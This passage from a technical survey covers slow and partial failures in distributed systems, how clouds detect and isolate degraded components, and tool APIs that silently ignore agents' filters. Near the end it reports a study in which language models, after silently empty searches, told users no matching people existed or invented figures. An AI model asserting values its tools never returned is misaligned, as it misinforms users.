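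In HDFS, one slow disk cut the throughput of file lookups by a factor of 233, even though lookups need only memory. One master machine keeps the list of files in memory and uses the same ten threads to look up files and to record changes on disk. When there were many changes to record, all ten threads ended up waiting for the slow disk, and none were left to handle lookups.

A ZooKeeper leader sends each update to several followers and treats it as complete once a majority have it, so it doesn't have to wait for a slow follower. One slow follower had no effect in a 30-second test, but in a longer test, the queue of updates waiting for that follower gradually filled the leader's memory. After 100 seconds, throughput fell from 90 requests per second to 3. The leader eventually crashed, and its replacement handled only 13 requests per second because it had to send the whole backlog to the same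 slow follower.

Cassandra did much better. A slow machine at worst roughly doubled its response times, except when the client required every copy of the data to respond. Cassandra uses separate threads for reading and writing, so stuck writes can't block reads, and it drops a request from memory after ten seconds without a reply. Slowness therefore spreads partly because of design choices that engineers can change.

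The experiments used 2013 versions under heavy load. A thousandfold slowdown is extreme, though the network card in the 100-machine cluster had slowed by a factor of a million. The experiments show what one slow part can do, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Bugs that slow hardware exposes

Dong and colleagues found similar weaknesses in more recent software. They searched the public bug records of ZooKeeper, HDFS, HBase, Cassandra and MapReduce (the part of Hadoop that runs jobs) for terms such as "slow disk" and "slow NIC" (network card). They discarded minor problems and read the rest, which left 48 failures reported between 2009 and 2023. A single slow device was enough to cause 43 of them. In 28, a machine could no longer provide some or all of its service.

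Developers at PagerDuty took five months to diagnose one ZooKeeper failure. The leader was sending a copy of its data to a new follower through a slow network card. To keep the data consistent, it locked each item against changes until that item had been sent. The transfer nearly stalled, and writes failed across the cluster, though reads still worked. The leader's heartbeats also kept arriving, so the followers did not elect a new leader. If the card had died, the heartbeats would have stopped and the cluster would have recovered. The developers fixed the bug by having the leader copy each item first and send the copy after releasing the lock.

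This kind of waiting caused about 42% of the failures. Another 35% came from faulty checks inside the software, which detected a delay but identified the wrong source or responded badly. In one HDFS case, a machine with a slow disk delayed the next machine in a chain. The slow machine reported the next one as broken, so the client removed the healthy machine and kept the slow one.

Ten of the 48 failures were silent, meaning data became unavailable or inconsistent without a clear alarm. In an HBase case, a slow device caused a write to time out. HBase reported to the client that the write had failed and undid it, but only on the main copy. The other copies kept the new data and no longer matched the main one.

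Dong and colleagues also built a testing tool, Sieve, that inserts delays at points where a program holds a lock or has set a timeout. It found six new bugs, two of which developers have confirmed, and reproduced 34 of the 48 old failures, but none of the ten silent ones. Sieve could usually find the right place for the delay, but it had no check for wrong or missing data. The study relies on bug reports that mention slow hardware, so it probably also misses failures that nobody traced to that cause.

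### Slow faults in AI training

Training a large AI model may use thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Because they exchange results at every step, each step takes as long as the slowest GPU needs. If 999 GPUs need one second and one needs 1.3, the job takes 30% longer, although the average GPU is only 0.03% slower.

*GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied slow faults in a shared cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. The faults came from ageing or overheated devices, network congestion and programs competing for the same resources. They made large jobs take 1.34 times as long on average, and lasted from less than a minute to nearly ten hours. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average of 72 minutes for faults caused by network congestion. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), slow faults affected 59% of the jobs that used between 512 and 1,024 GPUs.

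Hardware was a much less important cause of slowdowns at ByteDance. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 training jobs from January to May 2024, each with at least 128 GPUs. They took records of how long each operation lasted, replaced those times with typical ones, and simulated how long each job would have taken if no GPU had lagged. By this measure, 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than in the simulation, and the worst wasted 45% of their resources.

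But jobs more often slowed because some GPUs had more work than others, or because a program paused to free unused memory. Faulty servers were not a significant cause, so a slow training job is weak evidence of a slow device. Differences between the clusters probably explain part of the contrast with Wu and colleagues' results. ByteDance gave each job its own GPUs and built more network capacity than it needed, which removed two of the main causes of slowness in the shared cluster. Lin and colleagues also counted any lag, including lag caused by how engineers had divided the work.

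Ordinary measurements can also mislead operators about the cause of a slowdown. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU holding up the others typically records the shortest time for exchanging data, because it arrives last, while the healthy GPUs' times include waiting for it. *Guard* (2026) describes training runs in which a better CPU setting raised speed by up to 15% without changing how busy the GPUs appeared. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, operators had no record of the speed of each step and noticed slow machines only when one training session ran slower than another.

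Parts of a chip can also slow down without stopping. *SLOTH* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studies AI chips in which many small cores pass data to each other. If one core slows down, queues of waiting data can absorb the delay for a while. By the time the slowdown is visible from outside, that core may have recovered, and the cores that were waiting for it look slow.

### From late answers to wrong ones

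A degraded search tool returns wrong data rather than late data, so the rates and diagnosis times for slow hardware don't carry over to agents' tools. The silent data corruption that faulty chips cause is a closer match. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's finding that such corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta's figure includes only corruption that interrupted training and was then traced as the cause.

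The patterns in slow hardware still suggest, by analogy, how a tool might go wrong over time. If the laboratory catalogue's search stopped applying its storage filter, the fault would last until somebody repaired it, like constant slowness in hardware. But a test that used a different filter might still pass, as small packets got through the network that lost large ones.

An intermittent fault would be harder to catch. Suppose five servers share the catalogue's queries equally and at random, and one of them has last month's data. One query in five then returns an old count. A single test has an 80% chance of missing the fault, and ten tests have an 11% chance. An engineer who repeats the agent's query to investigate a wrong answer will probably get a correct one.

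Conversion can happen literally in an agent's tools, because a slow part can itself cause a wrong answer. Suppose the catalogue is instead spread over five servers, and the search adds up their counts but waits no more than two seconds. If one server has a slow disk, the search might return the total from the other four with status 200. The agent would receive a count that was too low, with no sign of the delay that caused the error. Neither the agent nor, perhaps, the owner of the search tool could inspect the disk.

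## How clouds detect and isolate degraded components

Detecting gray failures requires evidence that heartbeats don't provide. Engineers have used the errors a component's clients encounter, trial runs of the component's own operations, the performance of similar components, and the number of packets that arrive along each network path.

### Reports from clients

When a ZooKeeper follower requests a copy of the leader's data and the transfer fails, the follower logs the error locally, closes the connection and continues running. It doesn't alert any other program that the leader may be faulty. Huang, Guo and colleagues argue in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (2018) that many programs handle errors this way and so fail to use good evidence of gray failure. Their system, Panorama, makes each program report on the components it calls.

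A tool reads the system's source code, finds the points where one process or thread calls another, and adds code that reports whether the call succeeded. Each report names the component being called and what the caller was trying to do. A service on every machine stores these reports and exchanges them with other machines whose programs use the same component.

Panorama judges a component's health by grouping recent reports by caller and type of operation, then taking a majority vote among the callers for each type. If it used only the latest report, it would often miss a component that failed every second request, and if it acted on any negative report, one caller with a bad network connection could cause a healthy component to be marked unhealthy. Separating the operations helps when only some of them fail. In one test, a ZooKeeper leader with a faulty disk failed mainly at writes. A client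 that mixed reads and writes saw successes interspersed with timeouts, but Panorama reported the leader as unhealthy for as long as the fault lasted.

The first version of Panorama missed a failure in which a corrupted packet gave ZooKeeper a false length for a string. ZooKeeper tried to allocate that much memory, ran out, and lost the thread that prepares incoming requests. Callers detected no problem because they only added requests to a queue, which could hold about two billion, and Panorama counted every successful addition as evidence of health. Huang and colleagues changed Panorama to record such a request as pending until there is evidence that the component has finished it. Too many pending requests now count against the component. The change also catches calls that never return, which a caller can't report while it is waiting.

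The Panorama detector caught all 15 gray failures reproduced from real deployments of ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and HBase, taking between 0.2 and 7 seconds. Three other detectors, including the ones built into these systems, had 300 seconds for each failure and caught only one. They caught it after 86 seconds, when a partial fault in Cassandra had become so bad that the program spent most of its time clearing memory.

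In a 25-hour run of ZooKeeper under normal conditions, Panorama produced 797,219 verdicts. Only 705 were "unhealthy", all from the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. Panorama's majority vote also overruled a single overloaded follower that reported a healthy leader as unhealthy. But when many followers were overloaded, Panorama wrongly reported the leader as unhealthy, because a majority vote can't correct a problem that most of the followers share.

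The code Panorama adds slowed the systems by less than 3%. However, Panorama needs their source code, and someone has to mark which calls cross from one component to another. Marking the calls in HDFS took one researcher a day and a half.

### Trial runs of real operations

Clients can report only on work whose results they see. For example, an HDFS machine might stop moving data to less full machines while every read and write still succeeds. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, call this a partial failure, in which some of a program's functions break but the program keeps running. They studied 100 serious cases, 20 each from ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS, the Apache web server and Mesos, which divides a cluster's machines among programs.

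In 48 cases, part of the program got stuck. In 17, it became extremely slow. Another 15 failures silently lost data, left it inconsistent or produced wrong results. The median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours. Specific conditions, such as a bad input, a flaky disk or a fault in another program, triggered 71 of the failures. A health check that sends the same simple request every few seconds would probably miss many of these failures.

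The tool OmegaGen builds its checks from the code of the program it monitors. It looks for code that runs continuously and keeps the operations whose success depends on outside conditions, such as writing to a disk, waiting for a lock or requesting memory. It drops arithmetic, sorting and other steps that developers can test in advance. It turns the remaining operations into small checks, called watchdogs, which run alongside the program on copies of its current data. A watchdog raises an alarm if an operation returns an error, takes more than four seconds or becomes much slower than its recent average.

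ZooKeeper, for instance, locks each record while writing it out, as in the PagerDuty failure. To build its watchdog, OmegaGen reduces this routine to little more than the write. When Lou and colleagues reproduced a similar failure, the watchdog raised the alarm after 4.3 seconds, just past its time limit. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, it detected the failure in half a second but also raised six false alarms in five minutes.

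A watchdog that repeats a program's real operations can do harm, such as corrupting the program's data file by writing to it. OmegaGen therefore sends the watchdog's writes to a test file in the same folder, where they should encounter the same disk faults. This works less well on storage that spreads files over many disks, since the test file may end up on a healthy disk. For reads, the program and the watchdog share a single result. Instead of repeating messages to other machines, the watchdog normally runs a simple connection test. When the researchers turned these protections off, data files became corrupted and programs crashed or hung.

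OmegaGen's watchdogs detected 20 of 22 real failures in six systems, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, and identified the exact instruction that had failed in 11 cases. The best of four other methods detected 11 failures. A check on client responses, modelled on Panorama, detected only seven, because most of the failures were in internal functions that clients couldn't observe directly. This check may have been weaker than Panorama itself, which also collects reports from threads inside a program.

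The client check caught one failure that the watchdogs missed, in which a system kept assigning a job to a new machine whose address it couldn't look up. OmegaGen had left the faulty operation out of the watchdogs because the operation seemed to do little more than create some data.

The watchdogs raised no false alarms in 12 hours of moderate work without faults. Under heavier load, or with brief faults that the system could tolerate, up to 1.2% of checks were false alarms. At that rate, a check that runs every second would raise a false alarm about every 83 seconds. Before raising an alarm, OmegaGen can repeat the failed check or run a test that a developer has written for the affected function. This cut the highest rate to 0.07%, or about one false alarm every 24 minutes. The watchdogs reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%.

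Watchdogs were much less useful against silent errors. In one of the Apache cases, the server could answer a request for a script with an image. Such a reply may not be slow or cause an error, so a watchdog would need a correctness test, which a developer has to write.

Engineers can also test for partial failures before they happen in production. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024) presents Legolas, a testing tool that injects subtle faults into a system. Legolas found 20 new bugs in the latest releases of six popular systems.

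### Comparing machines with their peers

Panorama and OmegaGen mostly look for errors and stalled operations, but a component can slow down without causing either. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) gives the example of PCIe, the connection between a computer's processor and its drives or graphics cards. It can fall back to less than a tenth of its normal speed and still count as working, without reporting an error. Peer comparison can detect this kind of fault by measuring a component against similar ones doing similar work at the same time, so nobody has to decide in advance how fast it should be.

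Nutanix, which supplies storage clusters to other companies, had seen more than 25 outages in which one slow machine brought down a whole cluster. *IASO* (Panda, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) describes the detector Nutanix built in response. The detector uses the Cassandra database's existing counts of how many requests to each machine timed out and how many got a response.

Each machine gives every other machine a score from 1 (healthy) to 100 and updates it every five seconds. If there are at least 10 timeouts per 100 responses, the score doubles. Fewer timeouts raise it proportionally less, so one per 100 responses raises it by a tenth. If there are no timeouts, the score falls by about four points. A very slow machine's score can therefore go from 1 to 100 in 35 seconds, but it takes two minutes without a timeout to return to 1.

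These two minutes act as a probation period. Timeouts come in bursts even when the fault is constant, so the score dropped between bursts in earlier versions of IASO, which used raw counts or averages. A central server also waits for the scores to stay high. For each machine, it takes a value that 70% of the scores from the last ten minutes exceed. If one machine's value is far from the others', IASO treats that machine as slow.

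ZooKeeper required a different measurement, because its followers exchange data with the leader but not with one another. If the leader's network card is slow, writes to all the followers slow down together and none stands out. Panda and colleagues made each machine contact up to seven random peers every ten seconds, request a disk write from each, and record how long each took.

IASO caught 232 slow faults in seven months across about 39,000 machines. It isolated a slow machine within about ten minutes. It also flagged nine machines by mistake, and another 41 that were working normally by the time an engineer examined them. Panda and colleagues count only the nine as false positives and report a rate of 3.7%. If the other 41 were also mistakes, the rate would be almost 18%.

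Engineers didn't routinely report the slow machines that IASO missed, so the number is unknown, but two major outages occurred after IASO was introduced. A slow machine that handles few requests is especially easy to miss, because those requests may never time out.

### Comparing drives at equal load

Alibaba wanted to find individual slow drives in its data centres but, as a cloud provider, couldn't change its customers' software to collect timeouts. In *Perseus*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023) first tried a fixed limit on write times. On one solid-state drive, a 45-microsecond limit set off three alarms in about 20 minutes, as write times rose as high as 65 microseconds. The drive was healthy but had more data to write.

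A small example with invented numbers shows why changing the limit doesn't help. Suppose healthy drives in a machine take about 25 microseconds per write at a load of 4 megabytes per second, and about 60 at 12 megabytes per second. Allowing for normal variation, a reasonable limit would be 30 microseconds at the lower load and 70 at the higher one. Drive A is healthy and busy, while drive B is faulty and has little to do:

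| | Load | Time per write | Fixed limit of 45 | Limit at equal load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drive A (healthy)** | 12 MB/s | 60 µs | False alarm | 70 µs, no alarm |
| **Drive B (faulty)** | 4 MB/s | 40 µs | Missed | 30 µs, alarm |

A faulty drive under light load can respond faster than a healthy drive under heavy load. Any fixed latency limit low enough to catch the faulty drive would then also flag the healthy one. Comparing the two directly wouldn't help either, because the faulty drive is faster. It looks slow only when compared with other drives under the same load.

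Perseus works out the limits from each machine's own records. For three hours every evening, it records each drive's average write time and throughput every 15 seconds. It pools the records from all the drives in a machine, discards outliers, and fits a curve that gives the expected write time at each load. It then sets two limits above the curve, one that should cover 99.9% of normal variation and a second that should cover 95%.

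Perseus divides a drive's write time by the limit for its load to get a slowdown ratio, and a drive is slow when its ratio is above 1. Drive A's ratio is 60/70, or 0.86, and drive B's is 40/30, or 1.33, so only B is slow. Perseus ignores isolated spikes and records an event only when a drive is slow for much of a five-minute window. Even so, reporting every drive with one event would have flagged about 6,000 drives on a bad day.

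To find the serious cases, Perseus gives each drive points for how slow it was that evening and for how long. Under the stricter limit, engineers inspect a drive once it gets more than 40 points within 15 days. A slowdown ratio of 5 or more for at least two hours adds 100 points, so one evening is enough. A ratio between 1 and 2 for an hour and a half adds only 5, so it would take nine such evenings. This makes Perseus much slower than Panorama or IASO at detecting mild faults, though mild faults also do less damage each day.

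In ten months, Perseus found 304 slow drives among about 248,000. Lu and colleagues compared it with other methods on records from 41,000 drives, of which engineers or manufacturers had confirmed 315 as slow. About 99% of the drives Perseus flagged were slow, and it missed almost none of the slow ones. The best fixed limit based on statistics flagged no healthy drives but missed 48% of the slow ones. A method that compared each drive with the median of the others in its machine missed 43%.

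This test favours Perseus because Perseus originally found 304 of the 315 slow drives. A slow drive that nobody had noticed would count as healthy, so the real number of missed faults could be higher. An adapted version of IASO missed 76% of the slow cases, but Lu and colleagues had to replace the software timeouts it normally relies on.

The drives in a machine must also have similar workloads and be the same model. If a part they share fails, such as the card that connects them to the computer, they all slow down and the expected write time rises, so Perseus may not detect the problem.

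### Counting packets on each path

The packet-spraying networks used for AI training allow a more exact comparison, because every path should deliver almost the same number of packets from each transfer. Krebs and colleagues use this regularity in SpraySense. The sending computer sends the size of a transfer in advance, and the receiving switch counts the packets that arrive along each path. If one path delivers too few, the switch reports a fault.

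If N packets travel over k paths, each path should deliver N/k of them. A path that loses a fraction p of its packets will deliver pN/k fewer. The counts also vary by chance, typically by about √(N/k) if the switch chooses paths at random. The shortfall is therefore about p√(N/k) times the typical variation. Sending four times as many packets doubles this ratio, which makes the fault easier to distinguish from chance.

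Suppose switches choose paths at random, each path should deliver 20,000 packets, and one path loses 1%. Its count would be about 200 short, but chance alone typically changes the count by about 141, so the shortfall would be weak evidence of a fault. Krebs and colleagues' switches instead pick two paths at random and use the one with the shorter queue, which makes the counts more even. In their tests, 20,000 packets per path were then enough to detect a 1% loss every time without false alarms. Detecting a 0.5% loss took 60,000 packets per path.

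Other transfers can make the counts uneven if some links are out of service. To prevent this, each sending switch gives priority to one transfer at a time and measures only that one. In a simulation, this slowed competing transfers by 0.25%.

A path has two links, one up to a core switch and one down from it, and either could cause a shortfall. SpraySense compares reports from several transfers and identifies the link they share.

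In a network with 64 paths, SpraySense would need at most one training step of Llama-3 70B, a large language model, to detect a link that loses 1.5% of its packets, and at most five steps to detect one that loses 0.5%. Detecting the 0.5% loss with test packets would take about 31 million of them, whereas SpraySense adds one small packet per transfer. These results come from simulations and a small test network in which the researchers dropped packets at random, so the rate of false alarms in a working data centre is still unknown.

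SpraySense can't check links that the training job doesn't use. It also can't check the link between a server and its nearest switch, because all the packets in a transfer cross that link and there is no other path to compare it with. Simultaneous faults can also hide one another. When 2 of the 16 links between a pair of switches were faulty, the sender's replacement packets raised the counts on some faulty paths enough for them to pass the check.

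### Isolation and return to service

Once SpraySense locates a faulty link, the network can change its routing tables to avoid it. Panorama and OmegaGen only detect faults and leave the response to other software or engineers. IASO responds automatically. By default, it restarts the slow service and removes it from any leading role. It leaves other services on the same machine running, since a slow disk may not affect a service that works mainly in memory.

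Restarting is a reasonable first step, because many faults don't go away by themselves. In 68 of the 100 partial failures that Lou and colleagues studied, the program couldn't recover until somebody restarted or repaired it. Nutanix's customers can also have IASO shut down the virtual machine that runs the storage services, or the whole physical machine.

Each option has a drawback even when IASO's diagnosis is correct. With the default, a slow Cassandra machine keeps its old data but receives no new data, so the cluster stores two copies of new data instead of three. Shutting down the virtual machine makes the cluster move a lot of data to restore the missing copies elsewhere, even though engineers might soon fix the fault.

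In one case, a slow machine cut a cluster's throughput from about 100,000 operations per second to almost zero. IASO isolated the machine after ten minutes, and throughput returned to normal because the remaining machines had enough spare capacity. IASO also alerts an engineer to look for the cause. The median time to close these cases ranged from 65 to 234 hours, depending on the type of fault, so waiting for a diagnosis before isolating a machine could mean days of slow service. Once the machine is healthy, IASO reverses its changes and the machine resumes its former role.

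Panda and colleagues would rather isolate a healthy machine than miss a slow one, because a missed fault can stop the whole cluster for hours, while a false alarm temporarily leaves it less able to survive another failure. If a missed fault does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth isolating any machine with more than about a 1% chance of being faulty.

This calculation treats each machine separately, but each removal makes the next one more dangerous, as with Azure's full storage servers. IASO therefore isolates at most one machine in a cluster at a time. Alibaba removes at most three drives from any one machine for repair.

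Removing the slow drives at Alibaba cut the 99.99th-percentile write time of the affected machines by 48%. But 252 of the 315 slow drives in the test set had nothing wrong with them. Most of those were solid-state drives whose software ran on particular processor cores, and the operating system kept interrupting those cores to do other work. New drives in the same positions would have been just as slow. The engineers fixed the problem by changing how the operating system assigned its work.

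In another Alibaba cluster, taking a drive offline caused the slowdown. Each machine had 76 hard disks, numbered from 0 to 75, and one thread for each disk. To choose the thread, the software divided the disk's number by the number of working disks and took the remainder. When one disk went offline, the divisor fell to 75, so disks 0 and 75 had to share thread 0. This slowed two good disks, and isolating them would have slowed others. Perseus flagged 36 disks in this cluster before the engineers corrected the thread assignment.

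### What the methods assume

Panorama relies on callers to notice when a component fails them. They can report an error, a timeout or a reply with a missing field, but an agent that accepted the catalogue's wrong count of 90 frozen liver samples would report the search as healthy. If many agents accepted that count, a majority vote would still reach the wrong verdict, and their agreement would make it look more reliable.

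OmegaGen must be able to imitate an operation safely and detect when that operation has failed. Repeating a catalogue search is usually harmless, but repeating an order for samples could cause a second delivery. OmegaGen also needs the program's code, which people who run agents often don't have for their tools. They could still send test searches from outside, but they would need a way to recognise a wrong count.

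SpraySense knows how many packets to expect before they arrive, whereas an agent usually has no such figure for a search result.

IASO and Perseus need several similar components, most of them healthy. A storage machine at Alibaba has at least 12 drives, but a laboratory may have only one catalogue. If the laboratory ran five copies of the search, comparing their answers could expose a copy with last month's data. The comparison couldn't expose the ignored filter, because all five copies would run the same software and return 90.

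## Tools that report success and answer a different question

A search that ignores a misspelled filter may be running exactly as its developers wrote it. The servers are up and the replies are fast, so nobody has anything to repair, but the agent gets an answer to a question it didn't ask. This can happen in at least five ways:

| Mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Discarded filter** | The tool ignores a condition and returns too much | A people search ignores the company size "51-200" and returns 160,884 people |
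| **Unknown term** | The tool doesn't use the caller's word and returns nothing | The same search finds no one for "vice_president", because its own term is "vp" |
| **Reinterpreted value** | The tool gives a value a different meaning | A catalogue treats 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the agent meant 3 April |
| **Short page** | The tool returns only part of a list | A request for a software project's open issues returns 30 of more than 1,600 |
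| **Weakened request** | The agent asks for something less specific to fit the documentation | An agent looking for certified used cars searches for all used cars |

The date example is invented, but the others come from real services. In the last row, the tool does exactly what the agent asked, so even a perfect test of the tool would find no fault.

### Lenient by design

A server that receives a flawed request can reject it or process the parts it can. *HTTP Prefer* (Snell, 2014), a web standard, lets clients ask for "strict" or "lenient" handling but leaves the decision to the server.

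Some standards recommend leniency. HL7, which publishes the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, advises servers to ignore search parameters they don't recognise, partly because software between the client and the server may add its own. If a search uses a medical code that the server doesn't know, HL7 recommends returning an empty list, since no record can match. Dip and colleagues also count zero results as a correct reply to a mistyped value, whereas Li and colleagues count it as a silent failure. Both positions are defensible, because the reply follows the server's rules but still misinforms the client.

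As a safeguard, HL7's FHIR standard requires servers to return the parameters they actually used, in a link attached to the results, and requires clients to check them against the request. Ordinary software can do this every time, but an agent can do it only if the harness passes on the link and the model takes it into account. In *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), a discussion among FHIR developers, Chris Moesel called it dangerous for a healthcare server to ignore unsupported parameters.

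### Short pages and cut results

Servers usually split long lists into pages. GitHub's *About pagination* gives the example of a request that returns only 30 of a project's more than 1,600 open issues. The reply's header contains a link to the next page, but an agent that only counts the issues it received will report 30 open issues.

Services signal the end of a list in different ways. Google's *Pagination*, an API design rule, tells developers to reduce an oversized page request to the maximum instead of rejecting it. A page may hold fewer results than the client asked for, or none at all, even when more remain. The list has ended only when the reply contains no token for requesting another page. But Lightspeed's *2020-02 Search Endpoint Page Size Change* (2020), a notice from a retail software company, tells clients to keep fetching pages until they get an empty one. An agent that followed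 Lightspeed's advice on a service built to Google's rule could stop at an empty page while results remained.

Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research services, including six that cut oversized pages short without an error.

The harness can also shorten a result that the tool delivered in full. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studies an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux activity records. Its harness cut long results at a fixed length, shortening 3,827 of 11,189, even though the longest prompt used less than 6% of the model's context window. Because the fields always came in the same order, the cut kept removing the same ones. In one group of 742 calls, one list reached the model 99.3% of the time and another only 4.7%.

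Each cut left the result visibly malformed, so these losses weren't entirely silent. In a controlled test, the researchers reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed the list naming the faulty process. The agent still identified the process in all 15 runs because the name also appeared in other results, but it needed 43% more tool calls than with a harness that kept every field. An agent with only one source for a fact could not have recovered it this way.

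### Comparing an altered value with a valid one

Li and colleagues' test, SilentProbe, detects silent failures by comparing several calls to the same service. For each parameter, it makes one call without the parameter, one with a valid value, and others with altered values. The alterations imitate mistakes a language model might make, such as using a synonym, a different separator or a plural. The test then compares how many results each call returns and which five come first.

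In the people search, the base call leaves out the company size. The valid range "51,200" reduces the count, so the filter works, but "51-200" brings back the base total, so the service must have discarded it. The full set of verdicts is:

| Reply to the altered value | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same results as the valid value | The service understood |
| Same results as the base call | Discarded filter |
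| No results, though the valid value has some | Unknown term |
| Any other results | Reinterpreted value |

The test has to use live services, because a simulator built from documentation won't ignore a filter unless the documentation says the service does. But live data changes between calls. One count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between two calls for the same query, so Li and colleagues made every base call twice and allowed for that much variation. They later removed 37 altered calls to services whose base results didn't repeat. The test had classed 17 of these as reinterpreted values, but the data may have changed instead.

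The study started with 135 parameters and dropped 42 because even a valid value made no difference to the results. The test can't distinguish between a filter that every record satisfied and one that the service always ignores, so some of the 42 may be silent failures that the study missed. It dropped another 22 because the service rejected the supposedly valid value, which left 71.

### Rules in prose and rules in schemas

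An agent learns about a tool's parameters from a schema, a machine-readable description that can specify a parameter's type, range or allowed values. If the schema lists the allowed values in machine-readable form, software can reject any other value before sending the request. The schema can also contain explanations in ordinary English, and when the allowed values appear only there, the caller has to make sure it uses one of them.

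Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of allowed values, and only 15.2% had any constraint that software could check. Many of the others may not need one, such as a free-text search parameter that accepts anything. But 40.1% of the descriptions had at least one constraint that was written in prose and missing from the schema.

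That figure makes the problem look more common than it is for a single parameter, because the documents have 288 parameters each on average and one omission is enough for a document to count. Vocabularies that appeared only in prose, the usual source of unknown terms, affected 0.3% of the public parameters and 2.4% of those on Monid, the platform that Li and colleagues used for their live tests. The researchers suggest that many public schemas are generated from source code, which copies in the allowed values automatically, while people write descriptions for agents by hand.

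The live tests scored 219 altered values across 27 vendors. The services understood 47 of them. The rest divided sharply:

| Where the constraint appears | Honest error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| In a form software can check | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 17 | 44 |

Monid gives callers access to many vendors' services and checks each request against the service's schema. Its validator raised 110 of the 111 errors in the first row, so those requests never reached the vendors. The row therefore shows that a validator can enforce a rule in a schema, but it provides very little evidence of how the vendors would have handled the same mistakes. The 44 silent failures are better evidence about the vendors, because those requests passed the validator and failed afterwards.

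The validator also produced more useful errors. All 113 of its rejections named the faulty parameter and gave the legal values, which an agent can use to correct its call. The vendors' 14 rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which leaves the agent to guess. But the validator didn't catch every mistake. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services through Monid, four ignored it and returned normal results.

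The authors disclose that they are affiliated with the company that operates Monid. They point out that the findings are unflattering to the platform's vendors, but the findings also make a good case for a product that validates requests. The sample included only services that Monid offers, that don't change data and that cost at most two cents per call. The 219 calls covered only 71 parameters, so many of them tested the same parameter and are not independent evidence.

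### What agents did with an empty result

Li and colleagues next gave 12 language models tasks in everyday English, such as finding engineers at US companies. The main service was a different people search, and the test used three parameters whose allowed values appeared only in prose. For two of these parameters, the description gave every allowed value, and the models' calls failed silently in only 9 of 178 attempts. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, for example, the models chose the service's own term, "valid", all 23 times.

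The third parameter was the person's department. Its description gave only one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example, and the models' calls failed in all 88 attempts. Passing "engineering" returned nobody, and the accepted term for information security was "it".

To find out what a user would be told, the researchers let the models read the results, search again, and write an answer. Of 192 such runs, 94 ended with a search that returned no rows and no error. The models searched again in only 11 of these (12%), sometimes with exactly the same word, and none recovered a result. Those looking for security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", which are sensible synonyms, but none is closer to "it". One model removed the department filter, received a count of 42,619,384 people, and then tried "technology".

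In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no such people existed. In 28% it said this without any caveat. One reply, for example, said there are "no people working in engineering roles at US companies". In 12% it invented a figure. The models did not deny that people existed in control runs where the search returned real rows, so the empty results probably caused the denials.

The 12% detection rate counts only models that searched again, and probably understates how many suspected a problem. Most answers included some caution, and one suggested that the department value might need to be different. One model produced 8 of the roughly 11 invented figures, so that rate also depends heavily on it. It estimated that US companies employ five to seven million engineers, although the search had returned nothing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a study of agents that assert values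 their tools never returned, found that almost all of the variation depended on whether the tool signalled its failure.

Adding the department values to the schema reduced the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Listing the values worked mainly by guiding the models, which used a value outside the lists in only 3 of 395 calls. But the test could have missed some failures. The terms that Li and colleagues recovered include no obvious word for engineers, so a model that had to choose from them might search for "it" or "product" and get plausible but wrong people.

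The car search's documentation described a vehicle's condition as "used or new", but the service also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible cars. SilentProbe can't detect this mistake because the call is valid and the filter works. Adding the complete list of values eliminated the mistake, so a list can prevent a weakened request if it includes the term the agent needs.

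The models made 355 tool calls to the car search and one other additional service, with no unknown-term failures. One of the services listed no values for its language parameter, but every model correctly guessed standard codes such as "en" and "fr". The high failure rates therefore apply to a vocabulary that is neither published nor guessable. The agent tests cover only three vendors.

The main tests were also simpler than normal use because they showed models only the three relevant parameters. When the researchers showed models all 20 of one service's parameters, two models responded on every call by filling in values they couldn't have known, such as the marker for the next page. With the full set, some models would have had many more chances to trigger a silent failure.

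### Losses between the agent and the database

SilentProbe treats each service as a single unit, but a request may pass through several programs. In ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents, an agent reaches a database through a wrapper, a small program that calls the database's API. The API then retrieves the data. Information can be lost at each stage before the result reaches the agent.

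Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, traced such failures to their source. They had a language model look for likely problems in documentation, release notes and bug reports, then ran an agent on queries designed to trigger them. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They attributed 52 to the API, 25 to the wrapper, and 11 to either the database itself or the agent's interpretation. They couldn't place the other three.

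| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| **Database** | ChIP-Atlas merges a chemically modified protein with its ordinary form |
| **API** | BiGG Models leaves a model's organism blank, though the website shows it |
| **Wrapper** | The ClinVar wrapper omits which submissions count towards a genetic variant's overall classification |
| **Agent** | An agent treats a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 as a raw count |

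The score in the last row is −10 log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely a result is to be a false positive. A score of 500 means q is 10⁻⁵⁰, which is extremely strong statistical evidence, not a count. The wrapper returned valid data, but the agent needed the formula in the documentation to interpret it.

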